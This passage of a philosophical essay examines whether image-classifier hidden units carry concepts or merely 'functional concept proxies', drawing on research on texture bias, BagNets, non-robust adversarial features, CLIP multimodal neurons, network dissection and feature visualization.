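He compares it with a program by Patrick Winston that produced a description of arches from examples of arches and other things. Winston didn't give the program this description, but he did supply the vocabulary, including "left-of", "above" and "supported by". The program only had to combine these terms correctly, so one could say that the arch was implicit from the start.

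### What "self-developed" adds

The definition of an FCP does not cover its origin, so Boge adds a further claim when he calls FCPs *self-developed*: training produced them, and nobody specified them in advance. For example, the VGG-16 scene classifier has units that match snow and trees, although its training labels named only scenes. Boge also cites SciNet, a network that learned to predict the position of a simulated pendulum from its earlier positions. The network had to pass its information through three units. After training, one tracked the pendulum's damping constant, another tracked its spring constant, and the third barely varied.

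The distinction is partly one of degree. If the training labels include "dog", engineers have specified dogs as something to detect, so a hidden unit for ears is more clearly the product of training than a unit for dogs. Engineers also choose the architecture and the data. Boge concedes that someone might see only a difference of degree between Winston's program and modern networks, though he thinks it would be a large one.

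He finds it "plainly nonsensical" to say that an ordinary fitted formula develops FCPs. His example is Rydberg's formula, which gives the lines in a spectrum and has one adjustable constant. He argues that networks differ because they can fit almost any relation between inputs and outputs, adapt to many purposes and have a certain autonomy. The first of these can't be enough, because polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, given enough terms. A better reason is that training determines what a network's hidden units compute, whereas someone who fits a polynomial chooses the terms, such as x² or xy, beforehand and fits only their weights.

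This matters for Boge's larger claim about why networks are special in science, but it has no bearing on whether a unit means "snow". A unit can arise without anyone planning it and still track only pale pixels.

### Do people have proxies too?

Human concepts also fail in some tasks. Freiesleben gives the example of a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones. Does she have only a proxy for addition?

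Part of the answer is that the definition compares x with the role of a concept, not with perfect performance. If you mistake a dog for a sheep in fog, your concept "dog" still plays its role, because occasional mistakes in fog are part of how it works. This doesn't help with the child, though. Whatever she has plays the role of an adult's concept with positive numbers but not with negative ones, so it fits the definition of an FCP.

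Boge could accept this, because nothing in the definition prevents an FCP from being a concept itself. Someone who thinks whales are fish has a concept of whales. It plays the role of a biologist's concept when the task is to name animals in photographs, but not when the question is how whales breathe. So the definition as it stands doesn't distinguish FCPs from concepts, though Boge believes it does. He needs to add that x is not itself a concept, and then show this separately for each network. A failed task is not enough to show it. The child can extend what she knows to negative numbers and connect it with debts or temperatures, and the lack of such connections would make the dog unit a *mere* proxy.

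Another response is to treat having a concept as a matter of degree, as *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) does with a measure based on information theory. On this view, the child has the concept of addition to some extent, and the classifier perhaps has the concept of a dog to a much smaller extent. This fits the evidence about tasks fairly well, but it is a problem for Boge's view that networks have no content at all. He would need to explain why filling a small part of a concept's role gives a network no meaning, rather than a little.

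### The functionalist's objection

A functionalist holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Similarly, one might say that anything that traps or kills mice counts as a mousetrap (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). It would make no sense to call a device that catches mice well a "functional mousetrap proxy". By the same reasoning, if something in a network does everything the concept "dog" does, there seems to be no reason not to call it the concept.

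This is a good objection to the definition in the slides, but the published definition is already consistent with functionalism, because it excludes anything that plays the whole role in every task from being an FCP. The remaining disagreement is about how much the role includes. Functionalists define a mental state partly by its relations to other mental states, and some apply this to concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* explains a view on which having the concept "vixen" means being ready to infer "vixen" from "female fox", and "mammal" from "vixen". A dog unit with no links to "animal" or "leg" does not come close to playing such a role.

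But then it is hard to see how the unit could play *all* the same causal roles as the concept, even when it labels a photograph. While you label the photograph, your concept may also make you wonder whether the dog bites. And Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, notes that a thought's role includes the effects it would have had in other circumstances. If someone had asked you about legs, your concept would have supplied the answer, and the unit would not. So the two have different roles even in tasks where they lead to the same label. The definition is easier to defend if it requires only that x make the same contribution to success in each task in T. This requirement is weaker than the one Boge wrote, but it is enough for his examples.

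### Who chooses the tasks?

With a narrow enough set of tasks, almost anything is an FCP for almost anything else. For example, if every dog in a set of ten photographs stands on grass and nothing else does, a grass unit is an FCP for "dog" relative to the task of finding the dogs in those photographs.

People who use the term should state their tasks and defend the choice. Shea recommends something similar for the word "concept", which is to be clear about which attributes are meant and what they explain. For "dog", the tasks might include recognizing new breeds, dogs against new backgrounds and partly hidden dogs, all chosen before anyone looks at the network's results. These tasks would soon rule out a unit that responds to grass.

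Choosing the task that the unit *fails* is harder, because philosophers disagree about which inferential links a concept needs. PhilPapers' *Inferential theories of concepts* distinguishes local theories, on which a few inferences fix a concept, from holistic ones, on which many or all do. A strict holist would have to say that a vet and a small child have different concepts of dogs, because they draw different conclusions about them. A localist might leave out legs, since a dog with three legs is still a dog, and an atomist such as Fodor would leave out every inference. On either view, failing the hidden-legs task is no evidence that the unit is merely a proxy.

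On Boge's modest account, a concept needs links to some other concepts, but not to any particular one. So if a unit that responds to dogs contributes nothing to answering a question about legs, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't represent the concept "dog". The evidence would be much stronger if the unit contributed nothing to answering questions about legs, barking, puppies and being an animal, in a network that had the means to answer them.

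## What counts as a correlation between pixel patterns

According to Boge, a hidden unit's activation comes to correlate during training with distinctive pixel patterns in the pictures where people see dogs. If this explains what the network does, we don't need to add that the unit means "dog". But how much he is claiming depends on what counts as a pixel pattern, which could be anything from the brightness of one pixel to a rule involving all 150,528 numbers that encode a photograph given to VGG-16.

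### Two pixels

Suppose a picture has two pixels, and a separate coin toss makes each one dark (0) or bright (1). The label is 1 if the pixels differ and 0 if they match.

| Left pixel | Right pixel | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four pictures are equally likely. The label is 1 for half of the pictures with a bright left pixel and half of those with a dark one, so the left pixel doesn't correlate with the label. Neither does the right one, but the two pixels together determine the label.

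A network can solve this task with two hidden units. The first subtracts the right pixel's value from the left pixel's and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, so it is active only when a bright pixel is to the left of a dark one. The second does the same with the pixels swapped. The sum of the two activations is the label.

An engineer would probably call the first unit an edge detector, since an edge in an image is a place where brightness changes sharply. It is equally correct to say that the unit computes max(0, left − right), and the two descriptions give the same result for all four pictures. "Edge" can't mean the edge of an object here, because the pixels are random and there are no objects.

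This network works entirely by pixel correlations if the phrase covers pairs of pixels as well as single pixels, but not if it refers only to single pixels, because there are no single-pixel correlations to learn.

### From one pixel to any function of them all

In the narrowest sense of correlation, each pixel counts for or against a label by itself. A classifier of this kind multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds up the results. It might identify ski resorts better than chance if the lower half of those photographs tends to be bright, but no choice of weights would solve the two-pixel task.

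A somewhat wider sense covers small patches of the picture, wherever they appear. A patch showing a dog's eye would count in favour of "dog" whether it was above the nose or below it.

Wider again are textures and other surface statistics. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define a texture as a region with "spatially stationary statistics", which means roughly that the statistics are the same in every part of it. Fur is a texture by this definition. A whole dog isn't one, because its head looks different from its tail. A single bottle isn't a texture either, but a wall of bottles is. Another surface statistic is how much of a picture consists of fine detail and how much of broad areas of light and dark. (The ordering is only rough, since a small patch is often enough to recognise a texture.)

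In the widest sense, a pixel pattern is any function of the pixels whatever. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give this sense an exact form. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they rescale f so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1, and they call f useful if

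E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over all the pictures and their labels. In other words, f is useful if it correlates with the label.

To apply this to the two pixels, let −1 stand for dark and +1 for bright, and let the label y be +1 if the pixels differ and −1 if they match. Over the four pictures, the average of y times either pixel is 0. But the function −(left × right) equals y in all four, so its correlation with y is 1, the highest possible.

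Ilyas and colleagues note that their definition also covers a function that measures how "furry" an image is. So furriness is itself a pixel pattern in the widest sense, and "it responds to a pixel pattern" is not an alternative to "it responds to fur".

### A dilemma

Boge's thesis is testable in any of the narrow senses. If a classifier relies only on unordered patches, rearranging the patches should not change its labels. If it relies only on texture, changing only the object's outline should not change them. The thesis may turn out to be false, as the single-pixel version is for the two-pixel network, and it may be true of some image networks and false of others.

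Nobody needs to run a test to find a correlation in the widest sense, because the output of any image classifier that does better than chance is a function of the pixels that correlates with the label. This is true even of a perfect classifier. Freiesleben points out that under any loss, not just cross-entropy, the best possible predictor follows from the probability of the label given the pixels. A network could therefore reach perfection using only correlations in this wide sense.

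The wide sense even applies to a person sorting the same photographs on a screen. If she answers consistently, her answers are a function of the pixels, and that function correlates with the label. Since she has the concept "dog", a correlation of this kind can't be evidence that a network lacks it.

So the thesis is either a claim about particular networks that may be false or a truth about all classifiers that rules nothing out.

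Boge could answer that he doesn't need to rule anything out, only to explain the behaviour "equally well". But the fact that *some* function of the pixels correlates with the label doesn't explain why a network labels one sand dune "ski resort" and another "desert". To explain that, we have to say which function it is. We could specify it by writing out all the network's weights, but in principle we could also predict a person's answers from a complete description of her neurons, and nobody would conclude that she had no concepts.

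A better reply is that Boge means something between the narrow senses and the widest one. He says that the patterns of a network that mistook a panda for a gibbon "merely correlate (imperfectly)" with the things people recognise. On this reading, a pattern can be as complicated as you like, as long as it is only loosely linked to the object. For example, a pattern may occur with dogs in the training photographs but be absent when a dog is clearly visible, or appear where there is no dog.

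This version can be tested because it implies that some changes to a picture will alter the network's label even though people still see the same object. A network that gave the right label after every change of that kind would refute it. This version also explains why ordinary test photographs can't show whether it is true. As Freiesleben notes, the probabilities determine what the best predictor does only for pictures that can occur in the data. Two networks could both be perfect on those pictures and still label all others differently, because one tracks dogs and the other tracks something that happens to accompany them.

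The drawback is that the thesis becomes a matter of degree. People make mistakes in fog too, so the thesis holds only if the link is looser for networks than for people, and researchers have to measure it for each kind of network. They did much of this work between 2017 and 2019, mostly without philosophy in mind.

### Taking out the fine detail

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, asked why networks do so well on new photographs but fail after changes that people barely notice. They suspected that the networks had learned superficial statistics shared by the training and test photographs, so they looked for a way to change those statistics while keeping the objects recognisable.

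They used Fourier filtering. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine, and a filter removes some of the waves and recombines the rest. One of their filters removed all the waves above a certain fineness, which blurs a picture slightly. The other removed a random tenth of the waves, the same ones in every picture. They applied both to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, then trained networks on one version and tested them on all three (the original and the two filtered ones). Their deepest network, with 200 layers, had the following error rates.

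| Trained on | Tested on unfiltered | Tested without fine waves | Tested without random waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pictures | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Pictures without fine waves | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Pictures without random waves | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three kinds | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on ordinary photographs made more than four times as many errors once the fine waves were removed. A 92-layer network did about as badly, so depth made little difference. On photographs of house numbers, the 200-layer network's error rate rose from 1.9% to 8.3%. Jo and Bengio took these results as evidence that networks tend to learn surface statistics rather than abstract ideas of the objects.

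I would make the weaker claim that the networks relied on surface statistics to some extent. The network in the first row still labelled 77% of the blurred pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so most of what it used must have survived the filter. The comparison with people is also informal, because Jo and Bengio judged by eye that the objects remained recognisable.

The last row of the table is the most interesting for Boge's thesis, because training on all three kinds of picture nearly closed the gap. Jo and Bengio doubted that such a network had learned anything more abstract. They thought it had probably acquired a superficial tolerance for these particular filters, and that some other alteration might open a new gap. They may well have been right, but if every success counts only as tolerance for one more alteration, we are back with the version of the thesis that no result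 could count against.

### Small patches in any order

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network for which the unordered-patch version of the thesis is true by design, then tested how well it performed.

A BagNet processes each small square of a photograph separately and scores how strongly it counts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It then averages the scores over all the squares, and the categories with the highest averages are its answers. A square's scores don't depend on its position or on the rest of the picture, so five wheels and nothing else would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

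Whether a BagNet can solve the two-pixel task depends on the size of its squares. With squares of one pixel it couldn't, because its total for a mixed pair would always lie halfway between its totals for two dark pixels and two bright ones, and so could never exceed both. A BagNet with squares two pixels wide could solve the task easily.

Brendel and Bethge found that, with squares of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture, the network's five best guesses included the correct category 87.6% of the time. With squares of 17 by 17 pixels, they did so 80.5% of the time, about the same as for AlexNet, a leading network of 2012. Geirhos and colleagues later reported 70.0% for squares of 9 by 9 pixels, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50, the ordinary network on which BagNets are based.

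A BagNet simply adds up its evidence, so the researchers could see exactly which squares it had used. It often recognised the tench, a kind of fish, by human fingers in front of a greenish background, because people like to hold up their catch for the camera. It identified book jackets by the text on them and confused them with T-shirts that had writing on them. These are the kind of loose correlations that Boge needs. But it also recognised flamingos by their beaks. A beak fits into a small square, so even if the unordered-patch thesis is true of a network, one of its units could still mean "beak". The thesis excludes the network's using the shape of the whole bird.

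It doesn't follow that ordinary networks work this way. Brendel and Bethge tested several, including a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They scrambled photographs with a method that roughly preserves local patterns but destroys the overall layout. People found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

In another test, they blanked out separate squares of a photograph, first one at a time and then all at once. For a BagNet, the combined effect is exactly the sum of the single effects, as long as the squares are far enough apart. For VGG-16, this was nearly true when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. It was less true for deeper networks such as ResNet-152, which means that these networks combined information from distant parts of the picture.

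### Texture and shape

Around the same time, Geirhos and colleagues directly tested whether people and image networks rely more on shape or texture. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another, to make pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these, from 16 categories, to four networks and to people, who saw each one for 300 milliseconds. Many of the pictures were hard to recognise, so the researchers counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

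People chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For several years, researchers widely cited this result as showing that image networks detect textures rather than the objects people see.

Even in the original experiments, the preference for texture depended on the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues made a second version of ImageNet in which each photograph took on the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. It also had the right category among its top five guesses for 82.6% of ordinary photographs it had never seen. A BagNet with squares of 9 by 9 pixels, trained on the same painted pictures, got only 10.0% of them right by that measure. The painted pictures seem to have forced the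 ResNet to use larger patterns, which the BagNet could not use.

More recently, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argued that the experiment with mixed pictures was unfair to the networks. The "texture" of a picture often included colours and bits of outline. It also covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it. The human participants answered by clicking on icons showing the categories' silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

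Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is weakened, rather than setting cues against each other. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disturb the overall shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disturb the shape of the parts as well. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks labelled the altered pictures. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept.

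| | Overall shape disturbed | Shape of parts disturbed | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

On these figures, the older version of ResNet-50 depends far more on the shapes of parts than on texture. But I think the comparison between columns is less reliable than it looks. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in a picture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Some of the difference may therefore arise because they weakened texture less than shape. They also acknowledge that shuffling creates artificial borders between the pieces, and these borders could confuse a network by themselves.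 Comparisons within a column are safer, and in those the basic ResNet-50 is clearly more fragile than people are.

In a picture 224 pixels wide, the pieces are about 75 pixels wide in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. ResNet-50 handled the coarse grid but mostly failed on the fine one, which suggests that it used patterns wider than 37 pixels that usually fitted within 75. BagNets do well on ImageNet using only squares 33 pixels wide, so networks apparently use larger patterns when they can, even though smaller ones are enough to do well.

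None of the narrow senses fits all image networks. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures relied more on texture, and networks trained on medical images relied more on colour. It makes sense that a network for recognising fields and housing estates would depend on texture, because the two differ largely in texture when seen from above.

The rows for people and CLIP have almost the same profile, which is a problem for Boge's looser version. These changes, at least, show no looser link between pattern and object in CLIP than in people. This is limited evidence, because two classifiers can lose the same amount of accuracy by making quite different mistakes, and because the experiment used only 16 categories and pictures that a ResNet-50 had labelled confidently.

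### Patterns that people cannot see

All the patterns so far have been visible. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks also learn patterns in photographs that predict the label but that people can't see.

Ilyas and colleagues made training data from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered in ways that people can't see but that make a network give the wrong label. Boge uses such examples to argue that networks lack concepts. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the alteration adds a pattern that correlates with the wrong label in ordinary photographs, and doesn't just exploit a quirk of one network.

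They call a useful feature *robust* if it still correlates with the label after the worst small change anyone could make. In symbols, this requires

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0,

where δ is any change to the picture within a fixed small limit. A useful *non-robust* feature correlates with the label in ordinary pictures, but a small change can cancel or reverse the correlation. This is close to an exact statement of the loose link in Boge's reply.

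The main experiment had four steps:

1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and choose another label for it, say "cat".
2. Alter the pixels very slightly until an ordinary trained network labels the picture "cat".
3. Store the picture, which to a person still shows a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the results, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

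To a person, the new training set looks like a collection of mistakes. Someone who learned only from what they could see in it would do no better than chance at the final test. But on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the new network got 63.3% right. On a simplified version of ImageNet it got 87.9%. (Networks trained on the original photographs got 95.3% and 96.6%.)

In that version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random. They acknowledge that faint traces of visible features might therefore explain a little of the success. So they also ran a version with a fixed rule that, for instance, labelled every dog a "cat" and every cat a "bird". The visible features were then consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned them would do *worse* than chance on real photographs. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet.

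This is the best evidence for Boge's reply. The patterns are real, since they carry over to unaltered photographs. They can also be separated from the objects, since the researchers could put a cat pattern on a dog without anyone noticing. And they aren't specific to one network. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on such pictures and found that the kinds that learned most from them were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for a different network.

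The experiment doesn't measure how much an ordinary network depends on such patterns when the visible features also indicate the right answer. Networks also don't have to depend on them so heavily. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by a network that resists small changes. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that was accurate and much harder to fool.

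Later researchers have questioned what the invisible patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small, highly predictive pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, "invisible pattern" and "sign of a nose" may describe the same activation, and the experiment is weaker evidence about whether networks track meaningful parts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) concludes that the patterns are not real features, based on a stricter standard for usefulness. Under this standard, if the patterns are as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

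There is also evidence that some adversarial examples involve no such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. We therefore can't infer from an adversarial mistake alone that the network had learned a pixel correlation, because it may have learned nothing relevant about that kind of picture.

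### A photograph, a drawing and a word

In the experiments so far, the network's output depended on how an object looked. A unit that responded to the same thing in pictures that look nothing alike would be harder to explain in terms of pixel patterns, at least in the narrow senses.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described units of this kind in CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. OpenAI, which built CLIP, gives the example of a "Spider-Man" unit in its summary of the work. The unit responds to photographs of spiders, to the comic-book hero in costume or in a drawing, and to a picture of the written word "spider". OpenAI compares it to a human brain cell that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

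A photograph of a spider and the written word "spider" share no texture or overall shape, and they seem to share no small patches either. So no *single* pattern, in any of the narrow senses, explains what the unit does.

Boge could reply that the unit responds to a list of patterns, which might include a body with thin legs, a red mask with a web on it, and the row of letters. Training would have put them on one list because people use the word "spider" in captions for all of them. This suggestion is reasonable and fits OpenAI's remark that the units resemble "multi-faceted" ones in earlier networks, which respond to several distinct kinds of picture. On this view, the correlations hold between pixels and words as well as among pixels.

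Another unit in CLIP fits the suggestion fairly well. It responds to piggy banks and also to the string "$$$". The researchers activated it by writing dollar signs on a picture of a dog, and CLIP labeled the picture "piggy bank". People also connect dollar signs with money, but they wouldn't mistake the dog for a piggy bank. The unit tracks something more abstract than a texture or a shape, but its link to piggy banks is loose in the way Boge's reply requires.

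The evidence about these units is also limited. Goh and colleagues studied each unit mainly by collecting the pictures that activated it most strongly and generating new pictures to activate it even more. This doesn't show whether every drawing of Spider-Man activates the unit, or how often other things do. Single units don't account for everything CLIP can recognise, either. It could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit and supposed that the information was spread over many units.

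As with Alex, we can tell a list from something more general by testing new cases. Suppose engineers removed all embroidery from the training data and then showed the network an embroidered Spider-Man. If the unit had only learned a list, and embroidery looked unlike everything on it, the unit should stay inactive. If it responded, Boge could still correctly say that some function of the pixels covers the embroidery too, since some function always does. But unlike his list, the description "responds to Spider-Man" would have led us to expect that response.

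## How researchers assign meanings to hidden units

Researchers often name a hidden unit by looking for what the pictures that activate it most have in common. But people are good at finding themes in a handful of pictures, and the theme they find may play no role in the network. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers combined a layer's units at random and looked for the pieces of photographs that most activated each combination. Those pieces also seemed to have coherent themes.

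Network dissection replaces the impression with a measurement. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, and in 2020 Bau and colleagues applied a later version to VGG-16, the scene classifier with the snow unit.

### Network dissection

For a unit in the last convolutional layer, the method works as follows:

1. Show the network photographs that it was not trained on, and record the unit's 14 by 14 grid of activations for each.
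2. Enlarge each grid to the size of the photograph, filling in the values between grid points smoothly. This is called upsampling.
3. Find the threshold that only the top 1% of these values exceed, counting every position in every photograph. The unit counts as active wherever its value is above the threshold.
4. Use a segmentation program, which marks the pixels belonging to each thing in a picture, to locate 1,825 concepts in the same photographs. They include objects, parts of objects, materials and colours.
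5. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the unit's active area and the concept's area, divided by their combined area.
6. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, and ignore the label if the IoU is below 4%.

In symbols, for a unit u and a concept c,

IoU = P(c is present and u is active) / P(c is present or u is active),

where P is the share of all pixels in all the photographs. Because the threshold applies to the whole collection, a unit can be active over half of one photograph and nowhere in the next hundred.

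The 512 units of VGG-16's last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched only 28 object classes but slightly more parts (25). This roughly fits the common idea that networks detect parts first and then combine them into objects.

Unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%. The training labels included five places connected with flying (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway) but not "airplane", and photographs of these places don't always show an airplane.

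Bau and colleagues also tested the unit on ImageNet, whose pictures and categories were new to the network. They counted a picture as an airplane if the unit's highest activation anywhere in it was above 23.4. This rule separated ImageNet's two airplane categories from its other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on airplanes and on everything else, so guessing would score 50%.

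This is a striking result for a unit that nobody trained to find airplanes, but most pictures above the threshold may still show something else. Suppose the unit makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate, so that 85.6% of airplanes and 14.4% of other pictures pass the threshold. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are airplanes, so if all the categories were the same size, about 99 in every 100 pictures above the threshold would not show an airplane. A higher threshold would remove many of these pictures but would also miss more airplanes.

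### Is 9% a low score?

Freiesleben finds the IoU scores in the 2017 work unimpressive, since even the best examples reached only about 30%. He also objects that the researchers set the cut-off at 4% without explaining why.

Part of the answer is that the scores could not have been much higher. Suppose a concept covers 5% of all pixels. A unit is active on only 1%, so the overlap is at most 1% and the combined area is at least 5%. The IoU therefore cannot exceed 0.2, or 20%, even if every active pixel shows the concept. For a concept of this size, the scores work out like this:

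| Share of the unit's active area that shows the concept | IoU |
|---|---|
| 5% (active pixels fall at random) | 0.8% |
| 23% | 4% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 100% | 20% |

An IoU of 9% could therefore mean that half of a unit's active area is on the concept, ten times as much as expected by chance. The maximum possible IoU was even lower in 2017 because, according to Fong and Vedaldi, the method counted only the top 0.5% of activations. With that threshold, a unit could reach an IoU of 30% only for a concept that covered less than 1.7% of all pixels.

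The segmentation program used as the reference in 2020 also made errors. Its mean IoU on objects was only 23.4%, although its makers had trained it specifically for segmentation. These errors may explain some of the mismatch between unit 150 and airplanes.

However, Freiesleben is right about the cut-off. If a unit only just reaches 4% for a concept of this size, more than three quarters of its active area is on something else. That score is better than chance, since random placement gives at most 1% for a concept of any size, but it is weak evidence that the unit has any particular meaning.

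The ceiling can also produce a misleading label. Suppose a unit is active on 1% of all pixels. All of its active area is on buildings, which cover 20% of pixels, and 30% of it is on windows, which cover 2%. Its IoU is 5% with "building" and 11% with "window", so the method would label it a window unit, even though 70% of its active area is on other parts of buildings.

A longer list of concepts would not solve this. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, also points out that the method can only choose the best label from its list. If the right description is missing, the unit gets a wrong one. Letting people inspect the active areas avoids the fixed list, but the same area usually fits several descriptions. Räz suggests that the network may detect "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where we see a plane.

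### One concept, many units

Freiesleben's other complaint is that units and concepts don't correspond one to one. In a ResNet, which the 2017 researchers considered the most interpretable network they tested, only a small fraction of the units reached 4% overlap with any concept. Only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while "airplane" matched as many as 37. He also cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who found that training a network to make its units less selective for particular classes could improve its performance. If so, clearly labeled units may be an unnecessary by-product of training.

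The labels aren't simply an accident of measurement, though. If they were, random blends of units that carried the same information should match as many concepts as the units themselves, but the 2017 researchers found that the blends matched fewer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than they would be if any set of blends worked as well. So random blends can look coherent to a person who sees only their top pictures and still score worse when measured.

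Finding many units for one concept is a problem only if we assume that a single unit must represent the concept. Fong and Vedaldi tested this assumption on AlexNet and several other networks. For each of 682 concepts, they looked for the single unit that best marked out the concept's area, and trained a weighted combination of all the units in the layer to do the same. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of the concepts. They traced the failures mainly to concepts with few training examples and to very small objects. Performance peaked with 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

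A single unit could also contribute to several concepts. One AlexNet unit seemed to respond to the torsos of farm animals, and it helped mark out sheep, horses and cows. In many photographs, the best single unit for "dog" had no overlap with the dog, often because its activation never reached the threshold. Researchers can learn little about these cases from a label based on a unit's strongest activations.

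Each combination is a list of weights, so researchers can add, subtract and compare combinations. Adding the weights for "blue" to those for "grass" and subtracting those for "green" gave a list closest to the one for "sky". When the task was to tell whether a photograph contained a dog, the lists closest to the one for "dog" were those for "muzzle" and "paw".

This is weak evidence for the network of related concepts that Newen and Bartels require, though it looks a little like one. Photographs that contain a muzzle usually contain a dog, so two detectors trained on these photographs would have similar weights even if they had learned only which pixels occur together. The grass and sky result is harder to explain this way, but grass is usually green and the sky is often blue, so colour and other visual cues together might explain it.

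### Pictures made to activate a unit

Researchers can also make a picture that activates a unit strongly, instead of searching for one among photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) presents such pictures for every unit (or channel) of a network called GoogLeNet. The method starts from random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the unit's activation, and changes all the pixels slightly to raise that activation. After many repetitions, the noise may turn into something like a dog's face. The procedure resembles training, except that it adjusts the pixels instead of the weights.

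With no further guidance, the result can be a meaningless pattern with a very high activation, rather like an adversarial example. Researchers therefore add a penalty and look for the picture x that maximises

s(x) − λR(x),

where s(x) is the activation, R(x) measures how unnatural the picture looks (for instance, how sharply neighbouring pixels differ), and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty on rough pictures matters for Boge's thesis. If the pattern that most activates a "dog unit" looks like nothing recognizable, and a dog appears only after researchers require a natural-looking picture, then the picture doesn't show that the unit responds only to dogs. But the penalty contains no information about muzzles or ears, so these features must come from the network. The picture therefore shows that, among smooth images, dog-like ones activate the unit strongly.

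The pictures also depend on the random starting point and other choices. Freiesleben reproduces three pictures made for the same unit, in which people may see cat heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees. Researchers call such a unit *polysemantic*, which means it has several unrelated meanings. Freiesleben asks how we can be sure from such unrepresentative pictures that the unit has any meaning.

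In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), researchers deliberately made visualisations misleading by adding a "fooling circuit" to a network. They could then make the visualisations show anything they liked, such as the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same. The experiment proves that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to what the unit does with ordinary photographs, though it doesn't show that ordinary networks contain such circuits. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cites Zimmermann and colleagues, who found that visualisations gave people no better insight into a network than real photographs did.

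Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the usual pictures mislead because they are extreme. The picture with the highest activation may be nothing like a typical picture that activates the unit. Searching a collection for the top photographs has its own problem, because a slightly different cut-off can change which photographs people see. They propose drawing pictures at random with probabilities proportional to

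p(x) · exp(βs(x)),

where p(x) is how likely x is as a natural image, according to a model that generates images. With β = 0 this gives ordinary pictures, and a larger β favours pictures with a higher activation.

Researchers tested this method on 100 directions in DINOv3, a recent vision model. Four people rated how clearly each set of four pictures conveyed a common theme, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new pictures averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for pictures from an earlier method that simply maximises the activation.

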